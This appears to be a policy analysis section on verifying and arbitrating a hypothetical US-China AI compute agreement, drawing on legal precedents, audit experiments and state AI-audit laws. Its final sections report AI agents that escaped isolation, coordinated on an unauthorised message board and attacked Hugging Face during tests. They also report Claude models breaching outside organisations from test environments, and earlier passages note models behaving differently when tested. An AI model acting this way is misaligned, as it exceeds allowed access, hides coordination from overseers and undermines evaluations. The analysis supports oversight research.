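Extra layers can help or hurt, depending on how the agreement combines them. If an alarm from any one of six independent layers counts, and each has the same error rates, the system will almost never miss a violation, but it will produce about 140 false alarms a year. If a second independent check must confirm the first, false alarms fall to about one every four years and roughly three-quarters of confirmed alarms are real, but the chance of missing the violation rises from 10% to 19%. These figures also assume that the checks fail for unrelated reasons, but an unusual, innocent job might set off false alarms from both a power meter and a network tap.

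The response to an alarm should reflect these odds. If each of the 24 false alarms paused a site for two weeks, compliant sites would lose 48 of their combined 10,400 weeks of work, or less than half a percent. States might accept that loss, and a short automatic pause would fit Wagman's proposal for agreed brakes. They would be far less likely to accept automatic sanctions or the deletion of a model. Those measures would require someone to investigate about two alarms a month and decide which were real.

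### What people would still have to decide

Harack and colleagues leave open whether software alone could verify an agreement or people would have to step in when it gives an ambiguous signal. Such signals seem likely. The British and Norwegian teams could estimate their device's error rates in a laboratory, but in 2015 they were still working out how to interpret a result from an unknown object in a working facility. At B's site, a sensor might fail for six hours, or a repeated job might give a slightly different answer from the original. A would want to count either event as a violation, and B would want to ignore it.

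Equipment also can't resolve disputes over what the agreement means. The computers in the joint data centre could count the operations in a run, but they couldn't settle whether the count should include the trial answers from reinforcement learning. They could report both totals, say 9 × 10²⁵ operations without the answers and 1.1 × 10²⁶ with them. That would be progress, because an arbitration panel could then interpret the cap without seeing B's logs or visiting the site.

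Deeper disagreements are about what to measure. Baker and colleagues point out that verifying a technical limit does not show that the limit reduces the danger. Dong expects people to keep disputing where to set red lines and where test data comes from, and notes that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Several of Wagman's warning signs also require judgement. A machine can record a jump in chip use, but people would have to decide whether models' attempts to manipulate their tests had become "increasingly sophisticated".

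If the equipment can also restrict what chips do, someone must control that power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would guard against abuse. But if B is one of those parties, it can veto action against itself, as it could in a joint commission.

Finally, someone must certify the equipment. A and B could do this together at the start, when both want the agreement to work. But chips and software change often, and each new version would need approval. B could delay by finding fault with every update, much as it could reject every inspector by name. A and B could prevent this by agreeing that the last approved version stays in use until both accept a new one. If either claimed that the approved version was faulty, a neutral designator could choose a laboratory to test it. The laboratory would need to understand the device but would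 not need access to either side's models.

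## The case that great powers will not accept an outside judge

A neutral designator can choose a laboratory, an inspector or a presiding arbitrator, but the choice only helps if both governments accept it. Sceptics doubt that the United States or China would do so on a matter of national security. They can point out that in current talks, neither government has offered to be bound. They can also cite three disputes in which a great power accepted an outside judge in advance, then rejected that judge when a ruling threatened something it valued. These precedents challenge the idea that A and B can solve their problem by agreeing on a neutral before either has accused the other.

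### Low expectations in 2026

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that technical experts from both governments should exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. They do not think the talks should aim at a binding treaty, or even at shared norms. They reject former Biden administration official Chris McGuire's call for agreements that would place some limits on both countries' AI, because they consider it arms control. They also think Paul Triolo's proposal to define red lines goes too far for now.

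MacCarthy and Schonander's alternative is "parallel" action, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each government restrains itself for its own reasons, whether or not the other does. Their example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two sides negotiated when and how to announce this, but neither adopted the policy in exchange for the other's promise. MacCarthy and Schonander don't discuss arbitration, but their approach would leave an arbitrator with nothing to decide, because if B owes A no duty to stay below a cap, A's power readings can't show a breach.

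Other commentators expected just as little before the September summit. Kevin Allison of the Center for European Policy Analysis saw no realistic path to an AI agreement and expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, according to Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) in *AI Safety*. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai doubted that the two sides would get beyond a statement of principles, according to the Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. Events have supported them so far. The summit produced a dialogue and an incident channel. The November meeting in Shenzhen added a statement about human control of military AI, but neither side has explained how to carry it out, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

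Chinese officials have reason to distrust an outside judge, because a panel that could halt a Chinese training run would look like another way to contain China's technology. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become a means of containment, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The account also called for Washington to show first that safety rules restrain American companies equally, the Associated Press reported.

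Neither China nor the United States has given an outsider this kind of access at home, either. In *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, the analyst Poe Zhao writes that Chinese regulators can inspect training data, but no rule gives an independent evaluator ongoing access inside a laboratory while it develops a model. In the United States, such access was still only a proposal.

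These commentators disagree about how lasting the obstacle is. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts much of the blame on bureaucracy, because in both countries the agencies that can test advanced models lack authority and those with authority lack the expertise. Governments can reorganise agencies more easily than they can remove distrust. The roadmap predicts that one to two years of work would produce technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, not a single arms control treaty. Jiang thought concrete joint steps might need "some accident or crisis". The commentary is therefore good evidence that an AI agreement with an outside judge is not close, but weaker evidence that great powers would reject one after a disaster.

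### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States supported the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and took part in mining Nicaraguan harbours. It had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946 and had promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. On 6 April 1984 it announced that its acceptance would no longer cover disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued in the Court three days later, on 9 April.

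American lawyers first argued that the Court could not hear the case, but they lost that argument in November 1984. In January 1985 the United States withdrew from the proceedings, calling the conflict a political problem unsuited to a court. It also said that much of its evidence came from secret intelligence, which it would not present to a bench that included two judges from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. In October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

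The International Court of Justice ruled in June 1986 that the United States had unlawfully used force and intervened in Nicaragua, and that it owed compensation. The United States vetoed Security Council resolutions calling on it to comply and never paid. A new Nicaraguan government dropped the case in 1991.

A and B could answer one of the American objections by choosing their panel through the list procedure, which lets each side strike out names. Parties before the Court mostly have to accept its standing judges. The objection about intelligence is harder to answer, since A may have obtained its power readings through spies. A panel could examine such evidence privately, but A would still have to trust every arbitrator with its sources, and B could complain that it had no chance to respond.

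### The South China Sea arbitration

China and the Philippines both belong to the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires its parties to accept binding settlement of many maritime disputes. On 22 January 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration over China's claims in the South China Sea. China returned the notice and refused to take part. It argued that the dispute was really about sovereignty over islands, which the Convention does not cover, and about maritime boundaries, which China had excluded from compulsory settlement in 2006. It also said the two countries had agreed to negotiate.

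Under the Convention's default rule, each side names one of five arbitrators, and the two sides choose the other three together. If a side fails to act, the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea makes the appointments. The Philippines chose Rüdiger Wolfrum, a German judge. That tribunal's president, Shunji Yanai of Japan, appointed a Polish judge on China's behalf and then three more arbitrators. One of them soon withdrew, and Yanai completed the panel by appointing a replacement on 21 June, 150 days after the Philippines filed. This is close to the 130 days that A might wait under the UNCITRAL Rules.

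The panel ruled in July 2016 that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources beyond the zones the Convention allows. China declared the award null and void. Its officials attacked both the ruling and Yanai, who was from Japan, which had its own island dispute with China. He had also chaired a panel that advised Prime Minister Shinzo Abe on defence policy. Chinese officials also complained that the Philippines had paid the arbitrators. The Philippines had paid both countries' shares because China would not pay its own.

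China was partly responsible for the situation it complained about. By not taking part, it gave up its right to name one arbitrator and to help choose three others, and then objected that Yanai had chosen four of the five. But a gap in the Convention also made the complaint possible. The Convention requires a different appointer if the usual one is a national of one of the parties, but not if he or she comes from a third country in a similar dispute with one of them. A and B could close that gap by naming a backup appointing authority and stating which nationalities would disqualify an appointer in a given case. They would have to agree on this before a dispute arose, just as they would on the appointing authority itself.

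### The WTO's vacant appeals court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a stronger dispute system than most. A panel hears a complaint by one member against another, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, which normally has seven judges. One government can't stop a panel from forming. A defendant can refuse the first request for a panel, but the members must set one up at the second request unless they all agree not to. If the parties can't agree on the panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to choose them.

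A single member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can stop appeals, because members appoint the judges of its Appellate Body by consensus. An appeal needs three judges, and the United States objected to every appointment and reappointment for over two years until fewer than three remained, as JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019) reported. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members, for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

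A WTO member that loses before a panel can now appeal to an appeals court with no judges, which leaves the ruling without effect. Governments had made 25 "appeals into the void" by September, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). At the November meeting, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. It can't block a second request, but it can appeal into the void if it loses.

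The United States complains that the Appellate Body made new law, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (Office of the US Trade Representative, 2026) argues that limits on the judges' power are vital to American sovereignty because they prevent the country from becoming subject to rules that Congress has not approved. The objection predates President Trump's first term, since the Obama administration blocked the reappointment of an appeal judge in 2016.

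A panel on AI would face this complaint early. If it ruled that the trial answers from reinforcement learning count towards the cap, B could say that the arbitrators had invented a limit it never accepted. A and B could reduce this risk by letting their joint commission overturn an interpretation for future cases, provided both governments agreed. The WTO's experience also shows why every appointment needs a default rule. Its founders protected panels against obstruction but required consensus to appoint appeal judges, and the United States used that requirement to block appointments.

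### China's preference for mediation

China has never accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. For disputes over territory and security, it says it prefers negotiation between the states concerned, and more recently it has promoted mediation, which leaves the governments in control of the outcome.

In 2025 China helped to found the International Organization for Mediation (IOMed), based in Hong Kong. According to People's Daily's *HK's potential as global mediation capital highlighted*, Qi Dahai of the Chinese foreign ministry told a conference there that China was one of the leading countries behind IOMed and would keep funding its use by developing countries. Xinhua's *IOMed announces landmark maritime dispute settlement at Global Mediation Summit* (2026) reports that he wanted governments to treat mediation as a first choice instead of a passive alternative.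 The Standard's *IOMed achieves growth in membership and successful mediation cases* reports that 48 states had signed IOMed's convention and 19 had fully joined.

The organisation has yet to show that it can handle a dispute between rival powers. Its most publicised case was a commercial dispute over a chain of ship charters, involving parties from China and Singapore. If B were China, A would be unlikely to accept a mediator whose institution China helped to create and fund. But A and B could use a mediator from elsewhere, as the United States and Iran used Algeria before they set up their claims tribunal.

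Mediation also gives B time to finish its training run, because B loses nothing by talking for the 29 days the run needs. A mediator would be more useful if B had already agreed to pause the run or preserve its logs during the talks.

### Which treaties contain dispute clauses

The three precedents are famous because something went wrong, so they may give a distorted picture of what governments accept. Koremenos (2007), in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?*, avoided this problem by randomly sampling agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half had a clause on settling disputes. These clauses were more common where the parties faced a difficult problem, such as a strong temptation to cheat or uncertainty about how the agreement would work out.

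An AI agreement would have both problems, so her findings give some reason to expect it to include a dispute clause. But such a clause may only require the parties to consult, without providing for a judge. The major arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow had this weaker kind of clause and relied on joint commissions, and even the Chemical Weapons Convention sends a dispute to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. Security treaties therefore support the sceptics' case better than treaties in general do.

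### Where both powers accept outsiders

The United States and China do accept scrutiny by a neutral body in some areas. Both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention and admit its international inspectors.

But their acceptance has a limit. The American law that implements the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the Convention doesn't contain. This has little effect on routine visits to chemical plants, but it would matter a great deal in a challenge inspection. No government has requested a challenge inspection in the United States, so nobody knows whether a president would refuse one. If B passed a similar law, A would have a formal right to inspect but wouldn't learn until a crisis whether B would honor it.

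Both powers have also used the WTO's judges heavily. The United States has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member, according to the Mail & Guardian. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) reported that members have brought 55 new cases since the Appellate Body stopped working. In 2020, China helped found an interim arrangement whose members agree to send appeals to arbitration. By March 2026 it had 61 members and had resolved two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. China can therefore accept binding decisions by outsiders when the subject is trade.

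A ruling can also give the parties something to bargain over. In China's dispute with Türkiye over measures on electric vehicles, a panel issued its report in July 2026, and the two governments then jointly asked the WTO to delay adopting it while they looked for a solution. Likewise, A and B might settle more easily once a panel had told them who would probably win.

States that take part in dispute settlement do not always comply with the rulings. In April 2026 the United States was still reporting on a case about hot-rolled steel from Japan that it had lost in 2001, and Congress had yet to act on part of the ruling. In a case that China brought over American methods for calculating anti-dumping duties, the United States said only that it would consult interested parties. Trade rulings can still be useful when the loser does not comply, because the winner can raise its own tariffs in response.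 Under an AI agreement, one state might be unable to undo the advantage another gained from a model.

Still, Nicaragua and the Philippines were much weaker than the governments they sued, and neither could seriously punish a great power for ignoring the judge. An agreement between the United States and China would be different, because each could suspend its own limits if the other defied a ruling. Retaliation of this kind has helped enforce trade rulings, and reciprocal inspection relies on the same threat. The three precedents therefore show that a great power won't obey a ruling merely because a judge issued it, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do if defiance meant losing something it wanted from an equal.

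### Do states comply with binding rulings?

Two statistical studies compare binding and non-binding ways of settling disputes between states over land, maritime areas and rivers. Mitchell and Hensel (2007), in *International Institutions and Compliance with Agreements*, found that the parties were more likely to carry out a settlement when an international institution had issued a binding decision than when it had only helped them to talk. Gent and Shannon (2010), in *The Effectiveness of International Arbitration and Adjudication*, found that binding methods were also better at ending disputes than non-binding ones.

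Gent and Shannon suggest three reasons: a ruling creates a legal duty, defying it damages a government's reputation, and a leader can blame the judges for an unpopular concession. Being able to blame judges might have helped Moscow in the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, where neither side wanted to be seen giving in.

However, governments choose which disputes to submit to a judge. Suppose that of 100 disputes 40 are easy and 60 are hard, and that states carry out 90% of settlements in easy disputes and 40% in hard ones, whatever method they use. If they send 20 of the easy disputes to arbitration and mediate the rest, the compliance rate will be 90% for arbitration and about 53% for mediation, even though the method made no difference. The bias can also favor mediation, because states often turn to a judge only after talks have failed, which would leave judges with the hardest disputes.

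Gent and Shannon's later paper, *Decision Control and the Pursuit of Binding Conflict Management* (2011), suggests that the choice is far from random. They argue that states are reluctant to give up control over the outcome, especially on issues that matter greatly to them. Security disputes are therefore the least likely to appear in the binding group. Statistical adjustments can correct for measured differences, but they can't show how A and B would respond to a ruling in a kind of dispute that states have rarely submitted.

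An advisory ruling might overcome some of this reluctance, since a government can take part without promising to obey. Even a permanent member of the Security Council can change its position after a ruling it had no duty to follow. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain rejected the opinion at first, but in 2025 it signed a treaty to hand sovereignty to Mauritius. Other pressures contributed, and six years is far too long for a dispute about a training run.

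### A mediator with no power to enforce

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) gives a theoretical reason to think binding power may matter less than it seems. In its model, two states can either divide something valuable or fight over it, and each knows its own strength but not the other's. A weak state is tempted to claim that it is strong to get a larger share. In the model, a mediator who can only make suggestions can reduce the chance of conflict as much as an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement.

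In an invented example, states A and B are dividing gains worth 100, and each is equally likely to be strong or weak. If they fight, only 80 remains. Two states of equal strength would get 40 each, while a strong state facing a weak one would get 64 and leave it 16.

An equal split of the gains fails here. A strong state expects 52 from a conflict, the average of 40 and 64, so it rejects the 50 it would get from the split. The two sides fight unless both are weak, so the chance of conflict is 75%.

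A mediator can do better by asking each side privately how strong it is and then following a fixed rule. If both say they are weak, the mediator proposes an equal split. If one says it is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes 64 to 36 about 69% of the time and an equal split otherwise. If both say they are strong, the mediator proposes an equal split about 43% of the time and otherwise gives up, and they fight.

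A strong state that receives the equal proposal can't tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. Given the mediator's rule, there is about a 58% chance the opponent is strong, so fighting is worth about 50 and the state has no reason to refuse. A weak state gains nothing on average by claiming to be strong, because it risks fighting a strong opponent. The chance of conflict falls to about 14%.

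| What the outsider does | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| Always proposes an equal split | 75% |
| Tells each side what the other reported and proposes a matching split | At least 21% |
| Mediates with private reports and the rule above | 14% |
| Imposes a split after both sides, knowing their own strength, agree to take part | 14% |

The arbitrator could make a strong state accept about 60 against a weak one, even though the strong state would prefer to fight. The mediator gets the same average by sometimes offering 64 and sometimes 50. Neither can do better, because a strong state takes part only if it expects at least the 52 it could get by fighting, and a weak state must have no reason to lie.

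The result assumes that the mediator keeps the reports secret and follows the rule even when that means giving up and letting conflict happen, which a real mediator would find hard. It also assumes that the states can divide what they are arguing about, know the odds and the losses from fighting, and cannot reopen talks after the mediator gives up.

In this example, binding power becomes valuable if A and B accept an arbitrator before either state knows how strong it will be. Each then expects 40 from a conflict and 50 from an equal split, so both would agree to let the arbitrator impose the split. If the arbitrator could enforce it, there would be no conflict. The mediator could not prevent conflict in the same way, because a state that later turned out to be strong would refuse the split. But the arbitrator must be able to enforce the split, and the United States and China both showed that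 they could defy a ruling they had agreed in advance to accept.

The model is also about dividing gains, not finding facts. It could apply if A and B agreed that a run had exceeded the cap by 5% and were bargaining over what B should do about it, but it would not help them count the operations. They would probably need fact-finders for the count and a separate mediator for the remedy, because B would tell a mediator less if it expected its answers to appear in a public report.

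## Whether an inspector reports differently when a neutral party appoints it

Supporters of arbitration and of permanent inspectorates expect people to report more accurately when neither side chose them. Supporters of reciprocal inspection expect each side's own officials to do better when inspecting the other side, because loyalty makes them search harder. Two experiments, one on pollution auditors and one on arbitrators, tested whether their findings depend on who appoints them. Neither involved AI, but they help in judging the audit arrangements that American AI companies accepted or became subject to in 2026. Under nearly all of these arrangements, the company hires its own auditor.

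### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported a plant's true emissions could lose a customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the 473 plants it covered in Ahmedabad and Surat. According to 3ie, an organisation that funds and publishes evaluations of development programmes, 233 plants entered the new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

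The new system made four changes. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of the measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent agencies revisited a random sample of plants to check the auditors' readings, a practice called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

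Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully and falsely passed a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants also cut their emissions, which matters most for A and B because it suggests that better inspection can change the inspected party's behavior, as well as what others know about it.

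### How much was due to neutral assignment

The 233 plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment measured their combined effect and can't show what neutral assignment would have achieved alone. Back-checks might have kept auditors honest even if the plants had continued to choose their own auditors, or the fee might have mattered most, because an auditor who earns too little may skip the measurements.

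Assignment and back-checks could work in different ways, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year in profit from each AI company it audits and expects to keep each client for four more years. If a company can drop the auditor over a critical report, an honest one could lose the auditor $4 million. Now suppose that outsiders recheck one audit in ten and bar any auditor they catch lying.

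An auditor with 20 clients would risk $80 million in future profit by lying. At a one-in-ten chance of detection, its expected loss is $8 million, so it is better off telling the truth. An auditor with one client risks only $4 million, for an expected loss of $400,000, and is better off lying. Back-checks alone are enough to deter lying only if an auditor has more than ten clients.

If a neutral designator assigns the auditor and decides on renewal, the auditor loses no business by reporting honestly, so even an auditor with one client has no financial reason to lie. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, so few auditors will have ten such clients. Neutral assignment is therefore likely to matter more for AI audits than it would in a large market. But an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still sign a report after a quick look, and only a back-check would reveal this.

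A and B may therefore not get the full benefit of the Gujarat system if they copy only one part of it. An appointing authority uses its judgement to choose inspectors, whereas the Gujarat researchers used a lottery, which nobody can lobby or accuse of favouritism. A and B could get closer to the experiment by drawing inspectors at random from a list that both had approved.

### Arbitrators who know who chose them

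An appointment can also influence a report in ways unrelated to money. Lawyers have long suspected that arbitrators favour the party that appointed them, but past cases can't prove it, because parties look for arbitrators who already agree with them. For example, an American judge on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal might have voted for an American claimant because he felt he owed it to the US government, or because the government had picked someone who already agreed with it about such claims.

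The first of these explanations is an affiliation effect and the second is a selection effect. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, separated them with survey experiments on arbitration experts around the world. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, the researchers randomly assigned real arbitrators to two groups. One group learned which party had appointed them, and the other received blind appointments, in which they did not know.

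Arbitrators were randomly assigned to know or not know which party had appointed them, so selection could not explain a difference between the groups. Puig and Strezhnev concluded that professional arbitrators tend to favour the side that appointed them. This bias may be implicit, so even arbitrators who sincerely try to be neutral can have it. Hiding the appointer's identity prevents it because arbitrators don't know which party to favour.

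These were answers to a survey, and arbitrators in a real case could favour the party that appointed them more or less than the respondents did. They must justify their decision to two colleagues, which could restrain them, but they may also hope for another appointment from the same party. Blind appointment leaves the selection effect in place, because B can still nominate someone who reads agreements the way B does.

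The bias does more harm in an inspection than on a panel of three, where the two sides' appointees can offset each other. If only A's officials inspect B's data centre, nobody on the team is biased towards B. A and B could instead each nominate engineers from third countries, and a neutral designator could assemble the team without telling its members who nominated them. This would work only if both governments kept the secret, and each would be tempted to tell its own nominees.

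This result gives advocates of reciprocal inspection some support, since it suggests that A's inspectors would put A's interests first. But Puig and Strezhnev tested how experts judge a dispute, not how hard they search for evidence. Neither experiment tested whether a rival's inspector finds more violations than a neutral one.

### Who hires the auditor of an AI company

The rules that American states passed in 2026 govern companies, not governments, and most have not yet taken effect, but they show what legislators considered independent enough.

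Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, a large developer of advanced models must retain an independent third party to audit it every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). "Retain" means the company hires its own auditor, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the duty the same way.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before the governor signed it, bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The company may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the results. The auditor gets access to all materials it reasonably needs. In an arrangement that resembles managed access, the company can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid it to take notes or copies.

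The ban on payment by results does not cover the larger incentive in the example above. A company that pays this year's fee in full can still hire someone else next year, and the bill has no rule against dismissing an auditor for a critical report. It also has no procedure for resolving disagreements over the auditor's findings or which materials the auditor reasonably needs. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to get the audit, but the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million. The rules apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

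The company also controls much of what others learn from the audit. It publishes the auditor's report after removing trade secrets and security details, and the state also receives a redacted copy. The auditor must describe any material departure from the rules, but the company initially decides which passages it needs to remove.

The Illinois bill, like the agreement between A and B, sets its threshold for a covered model at 10²⁶ operations, but it is clearer because it expressly counts the computing used for reinforcement learning. A similar clause would leave A and B's inspectors much less to argue about.

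California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency must develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows these organisations to accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess. No company has to hire one, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

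California's state agency will therefore be a neutral party that decides which auditors enter the pool, but it won't assign them to individual audits. This excludes the least competent auditors, but a company can still look for the most lenient one in the pool. The agency could also assign auditors from the pool in rotation at little cost.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may audit compliance with California law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't assess its own work, and a company's former employees must wait 12 months before they audit work they were responsible for. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only forbids individuals to seek or accept a job there while they are working on the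 audit, so an auditor can join the company soon after signing a favourable report.

Two other provisions of AB 1405 would help in a dispute. Auditors must list any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, and must keep the documents behind their findings for ten years. A second auditor could use those documents for a back-check, but the law does not require one. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond. But the state would judge the auditor's conduct, and the law names nobody to decide whether the auditor's findings about the company were right.

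### Voluntary promises

President Trump and six technology companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent oversight committee on its board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method.

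The board committee receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems, according to the wording in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). If the auditor and the company's engineers disagree, the committee is the nearest thing to a judge. Its members are directors of the company under audit, even if they are independent of its managers. For A and B, the equivalent would be to let a committee of B's parliament decide whether B had broken the agreement.

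Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). An evaluator who works inside the company every day could see far more than an annual auditor. But a company that volunteers to host evaluators can also choose and dismiss them, unless it transfers those powers to someone else.

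The table compares the arrangements. Entries marked "probably" are inferences from the absence of any other rule.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can end its work | Who settles a disagreement over findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The company | The company | Probably the company | Nobody named |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may | Probably the company, while the state can end a designation | Nobody named |
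| California AB 1405 | Probably the company, from the register | Probably the company | Probably the company, while the state can remove an auditor from the register | Nobody named |
| White House Accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably the company | The board committee oversees repairs |
| Embedded evaluators | Probably the company | Probably the company | Probably the company | Nobody named |

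All five are closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. They have safeguards, such as the bans on payment by results, but none combines outside assignment, a central pool and back-checks.

### One auditor for several companies

An older proposal would weaken a single company's influence over its auditor. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) describe a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and other developers pause related work when they learn of the result. In one version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, who have all agreed to pause if any model fails.

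A shared auditor could apply the same test to every company, and a company that dismissed the auditor would have to leave the scheme in view of its competitors. The auditor could also compare companies without revealing one's secrets to another. This would suit countries A and B, which could jointly appoint one laboratory to test models from both.

But the duty to pause together could give every developer a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of failing a test in a given year, and that the failures are unrelated. The chance that at least one fails is about 41%, so each developer is about four times as likely to face a pause as it would be if only its own results counted. Rivals who would normally welcome strict tests of each other's models might then all want to avoid them. A neutral designator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor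 and fixing its term in advance, so that the developers could not jointly replace it after a bad result. Alaga and Schuett identify antitrust law as another obstacle to joint pauses, because it restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their work.

### METR and the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) in August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated the agents from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

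METR was fact-finding and has no legal power to demand a company's records, so it needed OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI also gave it about $400,000 in credits for the models it used in the investigation, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The company under investigation therefore covered most of what may have been a large bill, though in computing rather than cash.

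METR also relied on a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. It had good reason to use a model, because a person spending one minute on each message or file would need about 29 working weeks. But a related model might share the attackers' blind spots or interpret their reasoning too generously. METR could test for this by having people or a competitor's model reread a random sample. It would be harder to establish that the records were complete, because an investigator without a right of entry can check whether the files it receives are consistent but cannot be sure of finding out what is missing.

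METR's findings were unflattering to OpenAI, which suggests that an outside body can be candid even when it depends on its subject. METR's reputation may protect it, as having many clients protects the auditor in the example, because other companies and governments would stop listening to METR if they caught it shielding OpenAI. Some of its conclusions still depended on judgement, such as its judgement that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. A government that suspected OpenAI of hiding something worse would want a second team, paid by someone other than OpenAI, to check that conclusion against the same records.

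### When the test causes the harm

An inspector can also become part of the dispute. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed breaches at three organisations to misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

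Such an incident has at least two possible causes, a model that ignored its limits and a test that failed to contain it. If an outside firm set up the test, the firm has a reason to blame the model and the developer has a reason to blame the firm, so neither can give a neutral account of what went wrong. The developer is also in a stronger position, because it can stop the tests. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for a time after its incidents, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That may well have been the responsible choice, but in a dispute between states, B could use an inspector's mistake to justify shutting out every inspector.

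An AI agreement could separate the inspection from the investigation of any damage it causes. If an inspection tool damaged B's systems, a different team would investigate the damage while a replacement team continued the inspection. The agreement would also need a fund to compensate B, because otherwise B could fairly object to paying for damage from an inspection prompted by A's suspicion.

### A trial for AI audits

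A better experiment would vary the parts of the Gujarat package separately. Researchers could plant violations in records of training runs, such as a run above a computing limit or a missing week of logs, and give the records to audit firms. They would randomize whether the company or a neutral designator chose the auditor, whether the fee came from the company or a pool, and whether the auditor expected a back-check. This would make eight combinations, and the researchers would know the right answer in each case.

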